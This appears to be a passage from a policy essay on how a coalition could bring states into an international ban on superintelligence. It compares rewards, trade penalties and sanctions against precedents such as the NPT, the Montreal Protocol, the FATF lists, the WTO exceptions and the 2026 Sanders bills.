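A state with a serious AI programme would probably want more than cheap computing. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 post about what the United States could offer other governments, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which doesn't change the balance of power, from power-sharing, which does. Giving money is usually benefit-sharing, while giving real control over how a leading country uses its AI is power-sharing. The post suggests that a state giving up its own advanced programme may insist on power-sharing. Under a ban, that would mean a seat on the council with real authority. Even this might not persuade a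 government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant, but it could persuade one that mainly fears a rival building it first.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT is the best-known bargain of this kind. It recognises five nuclear powers and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits them all to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

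Researchers disagree about whether peaceful nuclear technology helped spread weapons. A nuclear power programme trains physicists and engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium. It also gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment that can make fuel for a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that civilian nuclear help made states more likely to seek weapons and eventually acquire them, even when suppliers only trained scientists or provided a research reactor. His later book covers American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986, according to the Rising Powers Initiative.

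Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that countries operating or building power reactors had not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other countries. Among states that had a weapons programme, those with power reactors were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but he thinks political effects offset this. A country with a power programme buys constantly from foreign firms and usually accepts inspections, so spies and inspectors have a good chance of noticing a weapons project. It also has more to lose from sanctions.

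Both could be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, many of which gave countries skills they could keep, while Miller studied power programmes, which can leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers for decades. The data also can't fully separate cause from effect, since a government that already wanted a bomb had an extra reason to ask for civilian help.

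Letting a state use computing power it doesn't control is probably the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear power programme under inspection. Teaching its engineers to train frontier models would be more like the help Fuhrmann warns about, because nobody can take the knowledge back.

### Whether a ban would treat states more equally

Many non-nuclear states think the nuclear powers have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament under Article VI of the NPT, which sets no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five powers are modernising their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, partly out of frustration with this record. Dennis and colleagues use the NPT as an example of safety rules that create lasting inequality and growing resentment.

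A ban on superintelligence would avoid the worst of this, because the MIRI draft's training limit would bind American and Chinese companies too. Those companies would give up the most, since they run nearly all the frontier projects.

However, poorer countries could object to the advantages the United States and China would keep. American and Chinese companies could continue selling access to powerful models they trained before the ban, and nobody else could legally train a model as powerful. A university in Kenya would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve even a medium-sized training run. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. The two governments could also amend the agreement by themselves, since other parties may recommend amendments but the council need not adopt them.

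These complaints are easier to address than those about the NPT, because meeting them would not require anyone to disarm. The agreement could guarantee members access to the older models at a regulated price and give other regions rotating council seats. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, but want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Seats without a veto would be a reasonable compromise.

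### What Ukraine and Libya taught other governments

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and sent its last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. In exchange, it also received Russian fuel for its power stations and American money for dismantling weapons. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

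The American and British promises were weaker than people often assume. The memorandum offered "assurances", and American officials avoided the word "guarantees" because it might have implied a duty to fight. The signatories promised to consult each other if a dispute arose about their commitments. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Western countries have since sent Ukraine a lot of military aid, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

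Ukraine may have been right to give up the warheads. To use them, it would have had to get around Russian controls, and keeping them would have meant isolation while its economy was collapsing. But a government considering giving up its chips will notice that the fuel and the money arrived, while the promise that depended on Russia's future restraint failed. Such a government would be wise to ask for as much as possible in advance, and for a precise statement of what each guarantor must do.

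Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011, NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

Nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt, so strictly speaking the Western governments did not break the deal. But North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament agreement had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. Libya was far from having a working bomb in 2003 and might never have built one, but the story was still useful to North Korea. A dictator who hopes superintelligence would keep him in power will want a promise that his regime will survive, and a democracy can't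 easily make a promise that binds its next government.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that states could make their promises more believable by proceeding in small, reversible steps, or by putting valuable assets in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the deal. The post also warns that these methods may fail once a country gets close to an overwhelming lead in AI, because it could then break any promise with few consequences. A ban that worked would remove this problem by keeping every country away from such a lead. American and Chinese promises should therefore be easier to believe under a ban than during a race.

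### Current offers and what poorer countries want

China has been the most active in courting other governments. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). At least seven more governments, including those of Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026). Its stated aims are cooperation and healthy development, with no mention of limits on training.

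The organisation could still matter a great deal to a ban, because its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia. If China joined the ban, it could use the organisation to bring some of these states along. If China refused, they would already belong to a rival group. American policy may be making that group more attractive, since the United States tightened its chip rules in November for several countries, including Brazil and Indonesia.

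The UN offers a forum open to every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues had suggested such a dialogue as a place to negotiate benefit-sharing. But neither body can bind governments, and neither has chips or money to hand out.

Some researchers would use access to chips as a reward for joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews related ideas and concludes that sharing AI resources could attract states behind the frontier.

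Most such proposals assume that AI will keep advancing. The Windfall Clause, for example, would have AI companies promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Under a ban, companies might never reach that threshold, so the coalition would have less to share than these plans suggest.

Many developing countries want the means to build and run their own AI, not just a share of the profits. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. A ban could allow much of this, because models for local languages or for spotting crop disease can stay well below the training limit.

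The poorest countries have more basic needs. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in low-income countries a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription costs a fifth or more of the average income. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* also warns that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. Cables, electricity and simple medical software would do these countries more good than a cluster of H100s, and would not help anyone build a superintelligence. But rich countries might not pay for them, since only five of 31 OECD members met the UN target for foreign aid in 2023.

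### Paying states to wait

Rewards can also encourage states to delay joining. In the 20-state example used earlier, four states restrain themselves and get 2 each, while a fifth gets 12 by staying out. Suppose the four members offer the fifth state 8 to join. It then gets 5 from the larger agreement plus the payment, for a total of 13. Each member also gets 5 but pays 2 toward the payment, which leaves 3. Everyone gains, but the state that held out gets more than four times as much as each state that joined at once, so every government would rather be the one that holds out.

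India's case shows that a state can benefit from holding out. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998 while outside the NPT. Yet in 2008 the United States persuaded the other main suppliers to let India buy civilian reactors and fuel, which they normally sold only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Pakistan then asked for similar treatment. In 1994, North Korea had already obtained a promise of two power reactors in return for freezing its weapons programme.

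A government might even start an AI project in order to be paid to give it up. The coalition could discourage this by basing any payment on the chips a state held before negotiations began. It could also publish one scale for all states and reduce the rewards each year, so that states that waited would receive less. Or it could pay only the real cost of complying, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for developing countries. But a coalition facing a dangerous holdout would be under great pressure to break its own rules and pay more, and the holdout would know it.

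### When the reward is a data centre

Computing power is an awkward reward because a state could use it for the training the coalition wants to prevent. If the 200,000 H100-equivalents mentioned above were all in one country and its government expelled the inspectors, that government could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under four hours. If the same chips were divided equally among 20 countries, any one of them would need three days.

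Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They prefer to keep the chips under supervision because the permitted uses are valuable. Their council could, however, cap production to stop members from building up a surplus.

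*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) partly defends this choice with a model of a race between two blocs. An agreement that leaves chips in place makes it easier to defect suddenly, but the first to defect may gain less, presumably because the other side can restart quickly too. That might deter a government that wants to win a race, but it helps little if the race itself is the danger, as MIRI believes.

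The safer course is to keep the chips elsewhere and let members use them over the internet. A state that broke the rules would lose its access and have no hardware to seize. But governments seeking independence would like this option least. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then have to accept whatever its supplier demanded.

Nuclear fuel suppliers faced a similar complaint. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan that eligible countries can buy from if their usual supply fails for reasons beyond their control. A coalition could similarly own data centres in several neutral countries and give every compliant member a fixed amount of computing time. Members could rely on that promise only if the United States and China gave up their veto over access.

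## Setting trade rules that make staying out costly

Rewards alone may encourage states to wait for a better offer, so a coalition would probably want to make waiting costly too. It could set standing trade rules for every non-participant, including one with no AI programme. A state that starts a forbidden programme would face additional, harsher penalties. In Barrett's model, the trade rules work if they cost an outsider more than it saves by staying out. The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of success.

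### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

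The protocol could take effect once at least 11 parties had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. When it took effect on 1 January 1989, its members were 29 countries and the European Community. Together they accounted for about 82% of consumption.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties in stages. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. From 1993, most parties also refused products from non-parties that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties considered extending the restrictions to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided that this was impractical. A non-party that could show it was obeying the same limits was exempt from these restrictions.

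Poorer countries got a ten-year delay, but China and India still refused to join without money. Both expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It had $160 million for its first three years, plus up to $80 million more, mainly in case China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich members have since paid in more than $4 billion. In 2009 the protocol and its parent convention became the first treaties that every UN member had ratified.

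### Was it the trade ban or the substitutes?

Barrett gives much of the credit to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. They stopped CFC factories from moving to countries outside the protocol, and they made membership more valuable as more countries joined. The effect is clearest among industrial exporters. South Korea, which sold refrigerators and electronics to members, joined in 1992, the year before the product ban. Taiwan could not join but followed the rules.

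But the benefits of giving up CFCs also far exceeded the costs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. Chemical companies found substitutes so quickly that by 1992 rich countries had moved the complete phase-out of CFCs forward to 1996.

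A later amendment offers a rough test. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The ban on trade with states outside the amendment does not start until 2033, yet more than 160 parties had joined by 2025. Some may have joined because they knew the ban was coming, but eight years is a long time to act ahead of it. Cheap substitutes and the fund probably explain most of the early joining.

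The trade ban therefore seems to have mattered most to middle-sized exporters, which had a lot to lose and no strong reason to keep using CFCs. China and India joined for money. No country thought CFCs would make it the world's most powerful state.

Superintelligence has substitutes for some purposes. A hospital or a bank can use older or narrower AI that the MIRI draft permits, and a government that wants AI mainly for its economy might accept that. But a government that hopes to use superintelligence to dominate its rivals has no substitute for it. Trade rules like Montreal's would probably bring in governments with mainly economic aims, but not those seeking dominance.

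### Chemical sales and financial lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also restricts trade with outsiders. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents and mustard gas | Forbidden |
| 2 | Ingredients with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, found in inks | Forbidden since 2000 |
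| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, used for plastics | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

The importing government promises in the certificate that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes and will not be resold, and it names the final users. The parties considered banning Schedule 3 sales to states outside the treaty as well but never agreed to do so.

These limits gave the chemical industry a reason to support the treaty. During the American debate over ratification in 1997, the industry's trade association warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. But Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside. The first three have military reasons for staying out, which lost chemical sales have not outweighed in almost 30 years. Syria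 joined only in 2013, under threat of an American attack.

A coalition could still copy the schedules. It could require an end-use certificate for the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, which would be less strict than the MIRI draft's presumption of denial.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on outsiders without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has 40 members. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, mainly because the FATF publishes lists of places with weak controls. The "grey list" is for governments that have agreed to fix their problems under supervision. The FATF calls on all countries to take extra precautions or countermeasures against those on its "black list", which in 2025 contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

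Most of the pressure from the grey list comes from private banks. A bank that deals with a listed country faces more paperwork and a higher risk of fines, so it may charge more or drop customers there. In 2021, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. (This is a fall in money coming in, not in GDP itself.)

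Other estimates of the effect are smaller. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from the SWIFT payment network and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Listed countries also tend to have other problems that scare investors away, and it is hard to separate the effects of those problems from the effect of listing. But countries clearly do change their laws to get off the list. Pakistan, which was on it from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 reforms to be removed.

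A coalition could publish a similar list of countries without adequate controls on AI computing. Banks and insurers might then avoid data centres there, which would hurt any country that relied on private investors. The coalition could judge countries by their rules rather than by membership, as the FATF does and as the exemption in the Montreal Protocol did. Taiwan could then stay off the list without formally joining. But a government might pass a law to satisfy the coalition and never enforce it. North Korea, which has little foreign banking left to lose, has ignored the FATF for years.

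### Climate clubs and the size of the penalty

The economist William Nordhaus worked out in 2015 how large a trade penalty would have to be to get countries to act on climate change. In his proposed "climate club", members agree on a minimum carbon price, the amount a polluter pays per ton of carbon dioxide. They also put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join at different carbon prices and tariffs.

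Without a tariff, the club collapses. A tariff of around 2% is enough to bring in most regions at a carbon price of up to about $25 a ton, but a price of $50 requires roughly 5% or more. At $100, many regions stay out even with a 10% tariff, because joining costs them more than the tariff does.

This threat is credible because carrying it out doesn't hurt members much. When a large market imposes a small tariff, foreign sellers usually cut their prices somewhat to keep their customers, so the tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports to one based on the carbon in each product, because a carbon tariff would be complicated to calculate and would affect too little trade to change a government's mind.

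Several of his assumptions fit a ban on superintelligence poorly. He assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. He also counted a club with 14 of 15 regions as a great success, which it would not be if the fifteenth could build superintelligence.

Whether a tariff persuades a country to join depends mostly on how much that country expects to gain by staying out. Suppose a country sells members goods worth 20% of its GDP and faces a 5% tariff. Even if its exporters absorb the whole tariff, they lose at most 1% of GDP. That loss might well persuade a government to join if it is staying out to avoid inspections or paperwork, but not if it expects superintelligence to transform its economy.

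In the earlier example, governments would lose 1,000 from a disaster. The one that gives up 10 by holding back and puts the risk at 0.1% comes out 9 ahead by refusing, so any penalty above 9 changes its decision. The one that gives up 200 and puts the risk at 10% comes out 100 ahead, so the penalty would have to exceed 100, about 11 times as much. A tariff that high would seriously damage members' own economies, particularly if the outsider made something they needed, like Taiwan's chips.

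A small tariff on everything would therefore be most useful early on, to recruit more members. To work, it would need to cover a large market. The United States, China and the European Union together buy well over a third of the world's traded goods, so most countries would find it hard to ignore a club that included all three. A club of only middle powers would have to rely on the European market.

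### Banning AI services from outside

A narrower rule would ban members from buying AI services that companies run or develop in non-participating countries. This would address the problem of outside companies undercutting those that pay for compliance. The Montreal Protocol's stages suggest how far such a ban could reach:

| Montreal Protocol | AI equivalent | Could members enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
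| CFCs | Rented computing in a non-party's data centres | Mostly, through large cloud companies |
| Products containing CFCs | Chatbots and other AI services | Partly |
| Products made with CFCs | Software, drugs or designs made with AI | Hardly at all |

Governments have already tried the measure in the middle row of the table. Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over privacy concerns, but anyone could still download the model and run it on their own computer. A ban would be easier to enforce on large companies, which have auditors and sign contracts, than on individuals.

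The last row would matter most to a country like India, which earns roughly $200 billion a year from software services. If members refused code written with unapproved AI, India would have a strong reason to join. But an inspector can't tell from a finished program which model its developers used, just as customs officers couldn't tell which solvent had cleaned a circuit board.

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so a coalition following their draft should probably exempt services that use approved models. A non-party could then sell those services but would lose the market for anything more advanced. That loss would be serious for investors in Gulf data centres who are counting on foreign customers, but it would not affect a secret government programme, which has no customers.

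### Two American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills in 2026 that would affect AI development in other countries. The first, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain laws. Section 4 would require the Commerce Secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without "comparable" laws. The export ban would also cover resale between foreign countries and within a single country.

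The required laws go far beyond safety. A government would have to review and approve AI products before release. It would also need laws to prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth AI creates. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and would have to create union jobs. Local communities would need the power to reject data centres.

Probably no country has all of these laws, and the United States would not have them either on the day the bill took effect. The export ban would start that day, so American companies would have to stop exporting AI hardware to almost every country, including close allies. The bill has no exception for allies and does not specify how similar a law must be to count as comparable. The construction moratorium could end when Congress passed the required laws, but the export ban in Section 4 has no end date.

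Section 4 is poorly designed as a penalty for refusing to ban superintelligence. A country could forbid superintelligence and still lose access to chips because its data centres hired non-union workers. Another could meet every condition without limiting training, since the listed laws require approval to release a product but not to develop it. The export ban also wouldn't cover chipmaking machines, because it applies only to hardware for use in AI data centres or for running and training AI at scale. Selling chips only to countries with matching rules is a sound idea, but the coalition would need a much shorter list of rules.

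The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since 25 March, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no further progress in August. A House version went to two committees on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. That threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's limit.

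According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would work with the State Department to seek the agreements. The summary sets no tariff or automatic penalty for countries that refuse.

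The domestic part of the bill could affect foreign companies more directly. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Deploying a foreign system with one of these traits in the United States would also be illegal, so the bill would work as an import ban without singling out any country. Reason objects that today's models, as the sponsors themselves describe them, would already be illegal. If so, American and foreign companies would both lose the American market for their best models.

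The technology think tank ITIF (2026) argued that the ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risk. This objection is strong if the United States acts alone, since keeping Chinese models out of the American market would not stop Chinese companies from training them. It would be much weaker if China agreed to the same limits.

Neither bill is law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). President Trump told the UN that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would only restrict AI systems from building better AI, and he hopes some Republicans will support it.

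### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate between each other's goods, not to raise tariffs above agreed limits and, in most cases, not to ban imports or exports. A tariff on every country that refused to join a superintelligence ban would break the promise not to discriminate, and often the promise on tariff limits. Nordhaus accepted that his climate club would need a change in trade law. AI services come under a separate WTO agreement, which also limits discrimination but leaves governments more freedom in sectors they have not opened to foreign companies.

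The best-known way around these rules is the national-security exception, Article XXI of the main trade agreement. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government can decide for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, ruling that panels can check whether an emergency exists. That case concerned Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, and the panel ruled for Russia because it found that the conflict with Ukraine was an emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

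A coalition could plausibly use Article XXI against a country that was racing to build superintelligence. It would have a harder time justifying a tariff on Kenyan coffee as necessary for its security if Kenya had no AI programme.

Another exception, Article XX, allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, or related to conserving natural resources, as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised way of protecting local industry. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles as American rules required. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, but in 2001 they accepted a revised version that let other countries use different methods if these worked about as well. A rule against dangerous AI that treated domestic and foreign systems alike would have a fair chance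 under this exception. A trade ban might too, if it exempted any country with equally effective controls, whether or not that country had joined the global ban.

The coalition could also ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 the WTO allowed governments to ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside a scheme against "conflict diamonds", which rebel groups sell to pay for wars. It has since renewed that waiver several times. A waiver formally needs the approval of three-quarters of the members, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a determined holdout could at least delay one.

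In practice, the coalition might suffer little from losing a WTO case. The WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave it unresolved. The bigger risk is that trading partners retaliate without waiting for a ruling. Iran and North Korea are not WTO members, so the coalition would not need a WTO exception to restrict trade with them.

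## Sanctioning a state that starts a forbidden programme

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would respond to a government that began training forbidden models with sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally seizing or disabling hardware. It offers North Korea as a good example of how to treat such a state, which is an odd choice because North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite being treated that way.

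### From visa bans to a full embargo

The table lists the main tools, starting with the mildest.

| Tool | What coalition members would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans | Refuse entry to officials, executives and their families | Little more than an inconvenience |
| Asset freezes | Block named people's money and property in member countries | Owners can move their money first |
| Bans on named firms | Forbid trade with a particular laboratory, chip importer or cloud company | The target can set up a new company |
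| Financial exclusion | Cut the country's banks off from members' banks | Ordinary trade suffers too |
| Secondary sanctions | Penalise companies in other countries that keep dealing with the target | Other governments resent them |
| Full embargo | Stop nearly all trade | Civilians pay most of the price |

Financial exclusion is powerful because most international trade uses a few currencies. A bank in Dubai that wants to pay a Taiwanese supplier in dollars usually needs an American bank to handle the payment, and the US government can forbid the American bank to do so. In 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The bank held only about $25 million of North Korean money, but banks elsewhere began dropping their North Korean customers for fear of being named too.

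Secondary sanctions reach companies over which the sanctioning government has no direct authority. The US Treasury made European and Asian firms choose between access to American financial markets and business with Iran, and many left Iran. It has also penalised companies in Malaysia for helping to sell Iranian oil. Malaysia is also a common route for smuggled AI chips.

Bans on named firms and secondary sanctions would probably damage an AI programme most, because it needs foreign chips, spare parts and perhaps rented computing. A visa ban would not slow a training run, though it might worry executives whose children study in the country imposing it.

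### How often sanctions work

The best-known evidence comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), in which Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 204 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode with a partly achieved goal and a modest contribution from sanctions, a 3 on each scale, therefore counts as a success.

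By this generous standard, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time. They did better when the demand was small, such as freeing a political prisoner:

| Goal | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |

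Giving up superintelligence would be a major change for any government that wanted it. Success also depends on the target. Sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% against autocracies, and in 46% against friendly countries but 19% against hostile ones. In seven of the nine successes against hostile countries, the sanctioning side also used or threatened force.

Critics think even these figures are too high. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the dataset and accepted only five, partly because he thought that force had decided many of the others.

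Sanctions imposed by the United States alone have also become less successful. Hufbauer's later count in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* gives 10 successes in 19 episodes before 1970 and 11 in 54 since.

The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger and newer. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The database records whether each goal ended in total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement or failure, or whether the sanctions continue. Exel Magazine gives the success rate as 30–50%. The paper that introduced the database in 2020, *The global sanctions data base*, found that the rate rose until 1995 and had fallen since. The two datasets count cases differently, so their similar overall figures are only mildly reassuring.

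Yalcin and colleagues also found that sanctions imposed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine cut its trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24% relative to trade with other countries. But it became cheaper for Russia to trade with China, India and Turkey, and the researchers think this could have offset Russia's losses or even left it better off. A coalition that included China would deny a sanctioned state the largest of these alternative trading partners.

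### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Both datasets leave out governments that never started a programme because they expected sanctions. Suppose 20 governments consider building a forbidden system and 16 drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other four go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find one success in four, although sanctions or the fear of them stopped 17 of the 20.

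Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this happened with nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear programmes much more likely. Miller compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and found that the threat then deterred states that relied heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection. Only insulated, inward-looking governments still tried to build a bomb, and they were the least likely to give in to sanctions. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

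Sanctions against programmes already under way worked in only three of 22 cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book. South Korea and Taiwan gave way, probably because they had started before Congress acted and had not expected to be punished.

The reviewers mostly accept Miller's argument but point out that other things changed at about the same time. The NPT took effect in 1970, and suppliers began to restrict nuclear exports a few years later. One reviewer, Andrew Coe, adds that the policy worked only because the Soviet Union also restrained its allies. If the United States had let its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own do the same. The United States and China would need a similar understanding about AI.

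Miller's finding is encouraging for a coalition that includes both countries, because most states with large numbers of AI chips depend heavily on one or the other. South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states would lose a great deal from sanctions. Russia and North Korea would lose less, but they also have far fewer chips.

The threat still has to be believable. In the earlier example, the government that was 100 better off refusing to join would be deterred only if it expected a penalty above 100. If it thought the coalition had only a one-in-four chance of following through, the penalty would have to exceed 400.

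A government must also believe that it won't be punished if it holds back. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has weakened this belief by punishing Iraq, Libya and Iran even after they limited their weapons programmes.

Building nuclear weapons does not free a country from sanctions, as North Korea's case shows. But a government that expects superintelligence to give it overwhelming power may also expect sanctions to stop mattering once it succeeds, in which case only the harm they do before then would deter it.

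### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced in 1993 that it was leaving, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under the 1994 deal with the United States, it froze the reactor and related plants that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. In return, it was to receive two power reactors, fuel oil until they were ready, and an easing of sanctions.

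The freeze lasted eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running the secret programme, the fuel shipments stopped, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

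The UN Security Council responded within a week, but mainly with bans on weapons, nuclear equipment and luxury goods. It began targeting the whole economy only after the fourth test, in 2016. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles. It had also capped fuel imports and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home.

These later sanctions damaged North Korea's economy. China, which accounts for over 90% of North Korea's trade, enforced them seriously for a while, and North Korean exports fell by more than 80% in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4% that year. Kim Jong Un met President Trump in 2018 and 2019 and asked for relief from most of the recent sanctions, but they could not agree on what Kim would give up in return.

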